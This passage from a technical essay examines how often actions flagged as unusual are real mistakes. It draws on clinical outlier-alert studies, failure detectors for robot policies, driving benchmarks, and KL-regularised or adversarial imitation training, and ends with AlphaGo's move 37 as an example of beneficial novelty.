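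One response is to learn the reward from the demonstrations too, as MOCI does. The observer then has to decide whether people avoid a place because they dislike it or because they may not go there. Chou and colleagues assume a known cost function largely to avoid this confusion. The difference matters because, in one of their examples, a learned penalty that was large enough to explain one demonstration was too small to keep the robot out of the forbidden area when it started somewhere else.

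Even small errors in the reward can make violations much more common. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward in CF-KKT with a neural network trained to predict it, average violations became roughly two to six times as frequent, depending on the task. For the four-legged robot with limited joint speeds, they rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per 1,000 steps. Violations fell in all five tasks when the network also learned how the reward changes with small changes in behaviour. But the researchers took that information from the true reward, which an observer who has to estimate the reward wouldn't have.

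Scobee and Sastry's walking experiment used a better method. They first recorded people crossing the same room without the obstacle, then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward from those walks instead of guessing what the volunteers cared about. Any change in the paths once the obstacle was added was then much more likely to be due to the obstacle than to a preference for walking along the wall. An observer in the hospital could similarly watch what the nurse does when the bed is empty. If the nurse takes the shortcut of lifting trays over empty beds, but never over a patient, the nurse clearly wants to save time and makes an exception because of the patient.

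Raising the stakes can also help show whether an action is forbidden or just disliked, because a large enough reward usually overrides a preference but not a strict prohibition. If the nurse takes route A during an emergency, the observer learns that the nurse had been avoiding it by choice, unless the hospital has a special rule for emergencies.

Even when the goal is known, the prohibition may not apply to the robot. Yang and Sibai cite a proof by Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) that, under certain conditions, ideal constraint inference finds both the failures and every situation from which the expert could no longer avoid them. A nurse pushing a heavy trolley has to slow down well before reaching the bed, so the inferred constraint would rule out travelling fast within three metres of it. A robot with better brakes could safely go closer at that speed, while one with worse brakes would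 have to slow down earlier than the nurse did.

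## How often are actions flagged for being unusual actually mistakes?

Whatever method flags an action, someone has to check whether the action was wrong. Doctors have done this for unusual treatments, and engineers have done similar checks on robots and self-driving cars. The share of flags that prove correct varies a great deal, both because some flagging methods are better than others and because mistakes are much rarer in some settings.

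### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a hospital records 1,000 actions, of which 20 are unacceptable. A flag catches 90% of the unacceptable actions and wrongly marks 10% of the acceptable ones. That gives 18 correct flags and 98 false alarms, so 18 of the 116 flagged actions are unacceptable, a precision of about 16%. Precision is this low even though an unacceptable action is nine times as likely to be flagged as an acceptable one.

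If p is the share of actions that are unacceptable, c the share of those that the flag catches, and f the share of acceptable actions that it wrongly marks, then

precision = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

The same flag can look excellent or useless depending on p:

| Unacceptable actions per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 99.8 | 2% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
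| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

When mistakes are rare, catching more of them barely improves precision. If the flag caught all 20 mistakes instead of 18, its precision would rise only to 17%. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but the flag would have to mark fewer than 2% of acceptable actions for half its flags to be correct.

A precision of 16% may still be good enough. The hypothesis behind the University of Pittsburgh's *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting* project is only that unusual treatment decisions are errors often enough to justify an alert. With 98 false alarms for 18 mistakes caught, the flag is worth having if catching a mistake does more than about 5.4 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. A flag that prompts a two-minute check of a drug order easily meets that standard if the wrong order could kill someone, at least while the person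 checking still reads the alerts.

### Unusual treatment after heart surgery

Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, looked for unusual decisions in the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients at a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area. A treatment can be rare just because the condition it treats is rare, so they compared each decision with what doctors usually did for patients in a similar condition. For each of 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs, they tried to build a model that estimated P(y|x), the probability that doctors would make decision y for a patient in condition x. The anomaly score was

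1 − P(y|x)

If 95% of similar patients got a drug and this patient didn't, the omission scored 0.95. The system scored each decision twice, first using the patient's condition before the decision and then their condition the next morning, and used the lower score. A decision that looked odd at first but sensible the next morning therefore raised no strong alert.

This method flags actions whose probability falls below a threshold, and it can fail badly when many good options share the probability. Treating each order as a yes-or-no decision partly avoids the problem, because each decision then has only two options.

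The researchers trained the models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and applied them to patients from 2005 and 2006. They picked 222 alerts of three kinds: a missing laboratory test, a missing drug, and a drug that doctors had continued when they would usually have stopped it. Fifteen physicians reviewed the alerts in groups of three, and an alert counted as true if at least two of the three found it useful.

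By that standard, 121 of the 222 alerts were true, or 55%. The rate rose from 25% for the lowest-scoring alerts to two thirds for the highest-scoring ones, so more unusual decisions were indeed more likely to deserve attention. However, the highest-scoring alerts were mostly about laboratory tests, which did better than the other alerts at every level. Subtracting the published counts for strong alerts from the totals separates the two effects:

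| Kind of alert | True alerts, score below 0.8 | True alerts, score of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 16 of 31 (52%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |
| Drug continued | 22 of 47 (47%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Missing drug | 17 of 45 (38%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| All | 55 of 123 (45%) | 66 of 99 (67%) |

If the strong alerts had had the same mix of kinds as the weaker ones, about 57% of them would have been true. So the difference in mix accounts for nearly half of the apparent improvement from 45% to 67%. For drugs, the evidence that more unusual decisions are more likely to be mistakes is quite weak, with only 29 strong alerts in total.

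These percentages are probably higher than a hospital would see in normal use. The researchers started with 4,870 alerts that were already among the most unusual for each test or drug. They then favoured alerts with high scores, to study strong anomalies more thoroughly, and patients with several alerts, to save the reviewers' time. Hauskrecht and colleagues point out that their rates compare well with those of existing drug-safety systems, whose users override between 49% and 96% of alerts. But those users were busy treating patients and may have dismissed some useful alerts, while the reviewers' only task was to judge each case.

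A useful alert also doesn't always indicate a mistake. The physicians judged whether the alert was useful and whether they would act on it, and a doctor can appreciate a reminder about a defensible decision. The physicians often disagreed with each other, too. Pairs of reviewers agreed about usefulness between 59% and 80% of the time, which for some pairs was only a little better than chance. No flag can match every expert's judgment when the experts disagree about which departures matter.

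### Why the doctors rejected alerts

In one false alarm, the system recommended continuing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a patient two days after heart surgery. Most such patients get it, but this one was bleeding and had gone back into surgery, where heparin could have been dangerous. The system used 9,282 features to describe each patient, but the bleeding appeared only in the doctors' written notes, which it couldn't use.

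In another case, the system recommended stopping warfarin, a different anti-clotting drug, because a test showed that the patient's blood was clotting unusually slowly. That would be a good reason to stop in many patients, but this one had a mechanical heart valve, for which doctors want slower clotting, and was partway through a routine switch from heparin to warfarin.

Hauskrecht and colleagues list several other causes of false alarms. Drugs interact, one laboratory panel can include tests that doctors also order separately, and doctors sometimes use a less common but acceptable way to monitor or treat a patient. Because each model considered one drug at a time, it could flag a drug as missing when the doctor had prescribed a substitute. The yes-or-no format therefore only partly avoided the problem of having several good options.

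These errors call for different remedies. Access to the notes might have prevented the heparin alert, because they recorded that the patient was bleeding. More information about the patient would not justify an alert about a good substitute, because the system was wrong about which treatments were acceptable. A hospital robot could make the same two errors about a nurse who waits behind a bed. It might fail to detect that a doctor is examining the patient, or it might wrongly classify waiting as unacceptable.

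Both of the correct alerts that the paper describes involved a missing treatment. One patient took levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before surgery. The hospital ordered a week's supply, the patient stayed longer, and nobody renewed the order. The other patient had low potassium and was taking a drug that lowers it further, but had no potassium supplement. In the levothyroxine case, at least, nobody seems to have decided to depart from normal treatment. An unusual action may well be better evidence of a mistake when it results from a lapse than when somebody chose it, although two examples are far too few to establish this.

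### From 222 alerts to a working ward

In 2016 the same team published a larger study, in which they trained models on 16,500 intensive-care cases and generated alerts for another 8,158. Eighteen clinicians reviewed 240 of the alerts, and between 44% and 71% were true, depending on the conditions. Drug alerts were again less often true than laboratory alerts (31% to 61%, compared with 44% to 75%).

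A preliminary summary, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues' *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, explains how the team controlled the number of alerts. Each drug or test had its own limit:

alert rate = α × how often doctors normally order it

With α set to 0.05, a drug that doctors order in 40% of cases could raise an alert in at most 2% of all cases. This limit stops the system from raising many alerts about a drug that hardly anyone needs, but it applies whether or not doctors are making more mistakes with that drug.

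The summary estimates that such a system would raise between 0.55 and 0.95 alerts per patient per day. In a unit with 20 patients, that is 11 to 19 alerts a day. At the summary's overall true-alert rate of 52%, about five to nine of those would be false alarms.

A trial that began in June 2025 is testing what happens when doctors see alerts like these as they treat patients. An intensive-care clinician reviews each alert along with the patient's record, and contacts the treating team only if the alert seems relevant (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*). Each unit averages 30 reviewed alerts per day, and about 5 of them reach the treating team, according to the trial summary on Syfrah (2025).

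So study clinicians passed on only about one alert in six, far fewer than the 44% to 71% that reviewers considered true in the earlier study. The two figures measure different things, because a study clinician might hold back an alert that is correct but unimportant, or one the team has obviously already dealt with. But the gap suggests that an alert must be considerably better to justify interrupting someone than to earn a reviewer's approval afterwards.

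Unlike the earlier studies, the trial also includes a comparison in which the system generates alerts for some beds and periods but nobody passes them on. If doctors restart a forgotten drug just as often without the alert, the alert was correct but made no difference. The plan is to enrol about 3,000 patients and follow the last of them until mid-2027.

### Unusual prescriptions

MedAware, a commercial outlier detection system, learns which prescriptions are likely in a given context, such as a particular dose for a particular kind of patient, and flags those that are very unlikely. Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017) evaluated it in *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, using outpatient records from practices affiliated with two American academic medical centres.

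The system screened the records of 747,985 patients and raised 15,693 alerts, about two per hundred patients. Schiff and colleagues then checked 300 of these alerts against the patients' charts. *Better medicine through machine learning* reports that about three quarters of them were valid, and that three quarters of the valid ones were clinically useful. So about 56% of the alerts in the sample were useful, almost exactly the rate among the heart-surgery patients.

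The similarity is partly luck, since the researchers chose the alerts differently and judged them by different standards. A quarter of the prescription alerts were ruled out without judging the treatment, because the chart didn't support them.

In a prospective study in 2019, Segal and colleagues followed MedAware in use at a hospital in Israel, whereas the American study had applied it to old records. According to the review *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, the system raised few alerts and few false alarms, and doctors changed some later orders because of it. Those changes are better evidence that the alerts mattered than a reviewer's opinion is. But the study covered a restricted group of patients at a single centre, and both studies evaluated a commercial product, so it would be valuable for researchers with no stake in it to replicate the results.

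Newer work often trains on labelled errors instead of looking for outliers. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (2026), a review of the field, describes a classifier trained on about 3,000 expert-labelled cases. It caught 80% of the errors in its test data. Its F1 score, which combines that share with precision, was 0.71, which implies that about 64% of the cases it flagged were errors. That isn't much higher than the rates for outlier alerts, and the cases are too different for a direct comparison. An advantage of this approach is that researchers can use the labels to count the errors the classifier missed.

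### A robot that never stops asking

Doctors can dismiss a false alarm and keep working, but a robot that uses its own uncertainty as a flag may stop its task and wait for a person.

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, describe a robot that requests a demonstration in two kinds of situation. In an unfamiliar situation, the nearest demonstrated example is too far away, by default more than three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. In an ambiguous one, the robot's classifier, which predicts the teacher's action, isn't confident enough in any single action. The robot acts on its own only if it passes both tests:

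distance to nearest example < distance limit, and confidence > confidence limit

In a simulated driving task, this robot needed fewer demonstrations than one whose teacher decided when to demonstrate. Asking about unfamiliar situations works well because each answer makes similar situations more familiar. Chernova and Veloso suggest that further demonstrations may also resolve ambiguity. That is true if the robot has seen too few examples or its sensors are noisy, but not if two actions are equally good, because then there is no single best action to learn.

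Suppose the nurse passes the bed on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the robot needs a confidence of 70% to act. Its confidence in passing left is about 50% after ten demonstrations and still about 50% after a thousand, though the estimate is more precise. The robot therefore stops at every bed and asks for help, and each answer gives it another example of something it can already do. If the nurse always passed on the left out of habit, the robot would ask for help far less often, but it would have learned less about what is acceptable.

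The method makes this outcome hard to avoid, because the confidence limit is meant to keep the robot from acting alone wherever demonstrations of different actions overlap. Low confidence in each likely action doesn't show whether all of them are acceptable, which is what matters for the robot's decision. If the robot could group passing left and passing right as "pass the bed", its confidence would be close to 100%.

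### Comparing the robot's action with the human's

Another way to raise a flag is to compare what the robot would do with what the human would do in the same situation. SafeDAgger, an algorithm that Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho proposed in 2016 for learning to drive, is built around this comparison. It treats a situation as unsafe for the learner when

‖learner's action − expert's action‖² > τ

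where τ is a fixed tolerance. Asking the expert every time would defeat the purpose, so the algorithm trains a second model to predict when the gap will be too large. The expert takes control in those situations and the learner drives in the rest. The expert's effort then goes into the situations where the learner has most to learn.

This is a sensible way to make training efficient, since a false alarm only adds an unnecessary example. But no choice of τ can make it a reliable test of whether an action is acceptable. Suppose a robot must steer 20 degrees left or right to get past the bed, and will hit it if it goes straight. On this occasion the nurse would go left.

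| Robot's action | Difference from the nurse's | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees left | 0 degrees | Yes |
| Straight ahead | 20 degrees | No |
| 20 degrees right | 40 degrees | Yes |

Driving into the bed is closer to what the nurse did than passing it on the right, so any tolerance small enough to flag the collision also flags passing on the right. The comparison would work if the robot measured its distance from the nearest acceptable action instead of from the nurse's, but someone would have to specify the other acceptable actions.

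### Detecting failure when success can look different each time

Many newer robots learn generative policies, which represent the range of demonstrated behaviour and pick an action from it at random. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that this lets them learn from people who do a task in different ways, but also makes them less predictable than older robots. The same robot may pass an obstacle on the left one time and on the right the next. A failure detector has to allow for this variation and still detect failures.

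One response is to flag a run as a possible failure when its observations and actions become unlike those in the robot's own successful runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) takes this approach. The detector needs no examples of failure, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect.

The remaining difficulty is where to set the threshold. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a simple rule. Its detector scores how abnormal each moment is, using a world model, meaning a learned model of how a scene normally develops. The threshold is the highest score from 19 successful runs of the robot.

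If a new successful run comes from the same source as the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The new run therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm. This is an example of conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds by ranking past cases. The 5% limit holds for any distribution of scores and applies to the whole run. If a run had 200 independent moments, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026% to keep the chance of any false alarm during the run at 5%.

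However, 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the researchers might have collected. If their runs were unusually smooth, the threshold would be too low. There is a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) that the actual false-alarm rate is above 10%.

The guarantee also doesn't determine which successful runs will trigger the alarm. Suppose a robot passes the bed on the right in one successful run out of twenty. There is a 38% chance that none of the 19 runs includes this, in which case the detector may flag the robot every time it passes on the right. Its false-alarm rate would then be 5%, as guaranteed, but all the false alarms would be for the same acceptable action.

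Tests of these detectors can make their precision look much higher than it would be in use. The surgical tests in simulation used 20 failed runs for each type of failure and 20 successful ones. On 20 failures and 20 successes, a detector that catches 90% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 18 correct alarms and 1 false one, a precision of 95%. If the robot fails in only 2% of its runs in use, the same detector would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones per thousand runs, a precision of 27%. The false-alarm rate is also hard to measure with only 20 successful runs, because a detector that wrongly flags 10% of successful runs has a 12% chance of raising no false alarms in the test.

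*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to reduce false alarms by flagging trouble only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its candidate actions are unusually varied. In a familiar corridor, a robot that could go left or right would not raise an alarm, even though its candidate actions vary widely. A newly painted corridor might be unfamiliar, but it would not raise an alarm if the candidate actions were similar. However, the detector can miss a mistake in a familiar place when the candidate actions vary little.

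A monitor can also look for failure directly. The surgical paper includes a comparison with a vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) that was given the video so far and written descriptions of the task and its possible failures. Such a monitor need not flag passing on the right, because no description of failure would mention it. But it gives only a yes or no, with no threshold that engineers can adjust to control false alarms, and someone has to think of the failures beforehand.

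### Distance from the human driver

Developers of self-driving cars have a huge supply of demonstrations, because every recorded drive shows what a person did. A common way to score a planned path is its average displacement error, the average distance between where the plan would put the car and where the human driver actually went:

average displacement error = (1/T) Σ ‖planned position at time t − human's position at time t‖

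where T is the number of moments compared. The score is cheap to calculate and needs no simulator. But suppose a human drives down a street at 10 metres per second. A plan that follows exactly the same line half a second later is 5 metres away from the human at every moment, while one that drifts a metre to the side, into a row of parked cars, is only 1 metre away. The dangerous plan gets the better score.

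In 2018, Felipe Codevilla and colleagues studied how well a model's error in predicting a human driver's actions indicates how it will actually drive in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two models with the same error could drive very differently. The correlation between error and driving quality became considerably stronger when the researchers chose the test data and error measure more carefully, so distance from a human has some value as a guide, but it was a poor one without that care.

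Part of the reason is that a model's errors don't change what happens next in a recording of a human driving. In actual driving, small steering errors that repeat in the same direction can take the car off the road, while larger errors that keep changing direction may cancel out. The model with the smaller errors still scores better when compared with the recording.

One alternative is to score a plan by its likely results. In NAVSIM, a benchmark built from 120 hours of recorded city driving, a model plans the car's path over the next four seconds. According to *NoRD* (2026), the benchmark then simulates that path and scores it on safety, progress and comfort. A plan that differs from the human's can still score well on all three.

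### Why Waymo asked people to rate several paths

*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, containing 4,021 driving segments chosen for being rare and difficult. In such situations, the recorded path is least likely to be the only good one. For a critical moment in a segment, trained raters scored three possible paths on five aspects of driving. Each path started with 10 points and lost some for each fault, and raters could take off more when several faults occurred together.

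A new plan's rater feedback score depends on how similar the plan is to the rated paths and how highly raters scored those paths. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) emphasises that the score measures agreement with human judgments, not with the driver's path. In the corridor, raters might give 10 points for passing left, 9 for passing right and 2 for driving straight at the bed. A robot that passed on the right would then score well even if the nurse had gone left.

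The best-rated path in each scene generally scored well, but ratings of the other two varied widely, and many of the third-ranked paths scored below 6. These poor paths are as useful as the good ones because they are labelled examples of what not to do, which recordings of good driving don't contain.

Three paths can't cover every acceptable action, though. If raters considered passing left, passing right and driving straight on, a robot that waited would resemble driving straight on at low speed more than either of the good options. Its low score would still be a false alarm caused by a missing option. The ratings reduce such false alarms but don't eliminate them, and they require trained people to grade every scene.

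An average score can also hide the occasional bad plans that a flag is meant to find. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) explains that the overall score is the mean of the scores for eleven categories of scene, and lists recent methods with totals of around 7.8 and 7.9 on the hidden test. A car whose plans all scored 8 would have the same mean as one whose plans scored 9 four times in five and 4 the rest of the time, but the difference would matter to a passenger.

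### Comparing hospitals, robots and cars

The most direct evidence about precision comes from hospitals, where experts judged whether individual flags were useful. Roughly half were, although the alerts were often selected to be promising. The robot detectors explicitly control false alarms, but their laboratory tests contain far more failures than ordinary work would. The driving benchmarks mostly score plans instead of flagging them, so they give no precision figure. A hospital's 55% and a robot detector's 5% can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of flags and the second is a share of successful runs.

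In all three fields, more than one action could be acceptable. Doctors had used a substitute drug, robots could pass on either side, and cars could safely take a different path. Knowing more about the situation helped only up to a point, because even a complete description of the patient, the corridor or the road leaves several acceptable actions. To do better, the observer needs information about the alternatives, either from people who judge them or from a simulation of their consequences.

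### The mistakes that nobody flagged

Precision does not measure how many mistakes the flag misses. In the opening example, 18 of the 116 flagged actions are mistakes, so precision is 16% regardless of how many mistakes are among the other 884 actions. If those contain 2 mistakes, the flag catches 90% of all mistakes, but if they contain 200, it catches about 8%.

The heart-surgery study could have missed mistakes in this way. Hauskrecht and colleagues kept only the models that predicted doctors' decisions reasonably well, so they dropped 138 of the 335 laboratory tests and 129 of the 407 models for missing drugs. They also left out tests and drugs that fewer than 20 patients had received. These were reasonable choices for testing whether alerts can be useful, but a mistake involving one of those drugs could not have raised an alert.

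An earlier study by the group, *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2007), measured both false alarms and missed cases. It looked for unusual decisions about whether to admit patients with pneumonia to hospital. At one setting, half of the flags were correct and the method caught 53% of the cases it should have found. For every 100 such cases, it therefore raised 53 false alarms and missed 47 cases that a review of the flags alone would not have revealed.

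To find mistakes that weren't flagged, people have to review some of the unflagged actions. Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach*, did this in a small study of intensive-care patients who hadn't received an expected drug. They gave physicians 12 deviations from usual care and 12 cases that were not deviations. A check of this size can expose a flag that misses many mistakes, but is unlikely to expose one that misses only a few. If 200 of the 884 unflagged actions were mistakes, a random sample of 12 would have only about a 5% chance of containing none. If only 2 were mistakes, that chance would be about 97%.

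Showing that mistakes are rare among unflagged actions is expensive because hospitals would have to pay doctors to review hundreds of ordinary cases. If reviewers find no mistakes in n randomly chosen unflagged actions, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After twelve clean cases, the rate could still be above 20%. Lowering the limit to 0.5% takes about 600 clean cases.

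Even then, the reviewers must be able to recognise the mistake. If nearly every doctor on a ward continues a drug for a day too long, a model trained on the ward's records will treat the extra day as normal. A doctor who stops the drug on time will get the alert, and a panel of colleagues from the same ward may well agree with it.

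## Does training an AI to stay close to people suppress good new behaviour?

A false alarm about a doctor's order wastes a few minutes of someone's time. If a designer builds the same comparison with people into an AI's training, each false alarm lowers the AI's score, and after enough of them the AI may stop taking the action. A robot trained this way would never wait behind the bed, so it would raise no flags for doing so.

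### Learning to pass for the nurse

Discriminator-based imitation trains two models against each other, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. One, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The learner earns more reward the more its behaviour looks like the expert's, and the two take turns to improve. The reward depends on D(s,a), the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert produced action a in situation s. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives one common formula:

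r(s,a) = −ln(1 − D(s,a))

Suppose the robot starts by trying five actions equally often, and the discriminator sees equal numbers of runs from the robot and the nurse. For each action, the best possible D is then the nurse's frequency divided by the sum of the nurse's and the robot's frequencies.

| Action | Nurse's share | Robot's share | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass left | 50% | 20% | 0.71 | 1.25 |
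| Pass right | 30% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Take the other corridor | 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Wait | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Lift the tray over the patient | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The robot gets no reward for waiting, just as it gets none for lifting the tray. As the robot passes left more often, the reward for doing so falls, and the process settles when the robot chooses each option as often as the nurse does. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023) states more generally that, against an arbitrarily powerful discriminator, the learner's best solution is the expert's own policy. The method therefore treats every detectable difference from the expert as a fault.

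Sun and van der Schaar point out in *Inverse-RLignment* that, with language models, a discriminator can learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of how good it is, because the demonstrations usually come from people or a stronger model. They suggest training it to tell apart the same model's answers from before and after fine-tuning (further training) on the demonstrations. Both versions share the model's quirks, so the remaining differences are more likely to reflect what the model learned from the demonstrations.

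### Ranking the human answer first

Another approach turns demonstrations into comparisons. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, present SPIN, which has a model answer the questions in a set of demonstrations and then trains it to prefer the demonstrated answers to its own. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

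ln(1 + exp(−t))

where t grows when the new model makes the demonstrated answer more likely than the old model did, or makes the old model's answer less likely. In the simplest version, doubling the first probability and halving the second cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.22. The improved model then writes a new set of answers to lose against, and the cycle repeats.

SPIN raised a model's average score on a set of standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further ordinary fine-tuning on the same data had stopped helping. The model was weaker than its demonstrators, so most of its differences from them were probably faults, but SPIN doesn't check whether they were. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how most commuters in Southampton travel. The preferred answer names buses, with a disclaimer about lacking current data, and the rejected one gives 55% for cars. SPIN ranks the preferred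 answer higher whichever is true. Chen and colleagues proved that training reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, which limits what the model can achieve.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that needs fewer than ten demonstrations. It ranks the demonstrations above everything the model writes, and ranks the model's later versions above its earlier ones. The justification is that an expert's answers are at least as good on average as anyone else's. But individual answers vary, so if the expert's answers average 8 out of 10 and the model's average 6, DITTO will still sometimes rank a 9 from the model below a 7 from the expert.

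Suppressing good new behaviour hardly matters in DITTO's main use, which is to write like a particular person. Sixteen people edited emails drafted by GPT-4, and the researchers trained a model on the edited emails. DITTO's win rate was 12 percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's and 27.9 points higher than that of prompts the participants had written themselves. Shaikh and colleagues also give a condition under which DITTO does better than the demonstrator, but it requires the demonstrator to be less than optimal, which contradicts the assumption behind the ranking.

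### The price of an unusual answer

The third method lets the learner pursue a reward but charges it for moving away from a reference policy. The charge is usually a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which earlier sections used to measure how well a model fits behaviour. For two policies P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y))

where the sum runs over all answers y. Suppose people give answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and a model gives each half the time. Then

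KL(model‖people) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

KL(people‖model) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

Both would be zero if the model matched people exactly. They differ because each averages over a different policy's answers.

Training then maximises

average reward − λ · KL(learner‖reference)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a language model, the reference is usually the same model before this stage of training, so "staying close to people" really means staying close to a model that learned largely from human text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the best policy under this objective:

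P(y) ∝ reference(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

This is the Boltzmann formula with each answer weighted by its reference probability. In Bayesian terms, the reference is the prior, and the reward is the evidence that can overturn it. The penalty therefore doesn't assume that an unusual answer is wrong, but it does require an unusual answer to earn its place. If the reference gives A 90% and B 10%, the best policy gives B as follows:

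| Strength of penalty, λ | Share of B if it is as good as A | Share of B if its reward is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.96% |

Weakening the penalty greatly increases the share of a better answer, but the share of an equally good one stays at 10%. So an acceptable action that people rarely take will remain rare unless it is better than what they usually do.

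The penalty also depends on how much variation the model of the demonstrator predicts. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) kept a modelled demonstrator's average action fixed, at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance, and reduced the spread around it. As the spread approached zero, the penalty became extremely large, and learning slowed or failed. For bell curves, a difference in average action adds a penalty equal to that difference squared, divided by twice the square of the demonstrator model's spread. If the nurse's average path and the robot's differ by 20 degrees, the added penalty is 2 when the model predicts a spread of 10 degrees, and 200 when it predicts 1 degree. Ten similar runs from a nurse with firm habits could easily produce a model with a 1-degree spread.

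### Cover every answer or settle on one

Fine-tuning on demonstrations minimises KL(people‖learner), the "forward" direction. This becomes infinite if the learner never does something that people do, so minimising it pushes the learner to give some probability to everything demonstrated. The "reverse" direction, KL(learner‖people), averages only over what the learner does. If a nurse passes left and right equally often and a robot always passes left, the reverse KL is only ln 2, or about 0.69, with no extra penalty for never passing right. Sun and van der Schaar show that discriminator training can minimise this reverse direction.

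A learner that can match people exactly reduces both to zero, so the direction matters most when it can't. Suppose the nurse passes left 49.5% of the time, passes right 49.5% of the time and clips the bed the other 1%. The robot's crude controller can follow only one of two policies.

| Robot's policy (left / straight at the bed / right) | KL(nurse‖robot) | KL(robot‖nurse) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
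| 98% / 1% / 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward direction favours the first policy, which drives at the bed a third of the time. The reverse direction favours the second, which nearly always takes one acceptable action and rarely takes the other. The second policy is clearly better for a robot that only has to get past the bed, but it may not be better for a learner that should know several ways to solve a problem in case one fails.

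GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when a model is trained with a reward, the reward, the reference and λ together determine which policy is best, so one can't assume that forward penalties preserve variety and reverse ones destroy it. Under a reverse penalty with λ at 0.001, if one answer's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 22,000, and one answer dominates. If the rewards are equal, the relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference, so the familiar answer remains more likely. Answers with equal rewards also keep their relative probabilities under a forward penalty, according to the formula for the best policy in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

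GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the reward. Their method, MARA, raises the reward of a good but rare answer by just enough to offset its lower probability under the reference model. In the two-answer case, adding λ · ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2λ, to B's reward makes A and B equally likely. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, MARA needs a way to identify good answers, so it can remove a penalty on novelty only where something else has established that the novelty is acceptable.

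### Move 37

A famous departure from human practice came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth row, which Go tradition strongly discourages at that stage. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human choosing it at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game.

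A monitor that flagged improbable moves would have flagged this one, and the commentators would have agreed with it. AlphaGo could play the move because its estimate of human play only guided its search, which judged moves by their chance of winning. Suppose instead that its designers had rewarded it with 1 for a win and applied a KL penalty, with weight λ, for departing from human play. The best policy would then choose such a move half the time only if it raised the chance of winning by λ · ln(9,999), or about 9.2λ, compared with the alternatives. That is about 9 percentage points if λ is 0.01 and 92 if λ is 0.1.

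People remember AlphaGo's move 37 because it worked. In the fourth game, after a brilliant move by Lee, AlphaGo played several strange moves that were bad, and it lost. The difference between the good surprise and the bad ones eventually showed in how the games developed, not in how unlikely a human was to play each move.

AlphaGo started from human games, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and learned by playing itself. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in human games. That network remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. So in Go, resemblance to strong players was a poor measure of strength once a program had surpassed them. The result depended on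 having an exact rule for who has won and a way to play millions of games quickly, neither of which is available in a hospital corridor.

### Games in which it pays to play like a person

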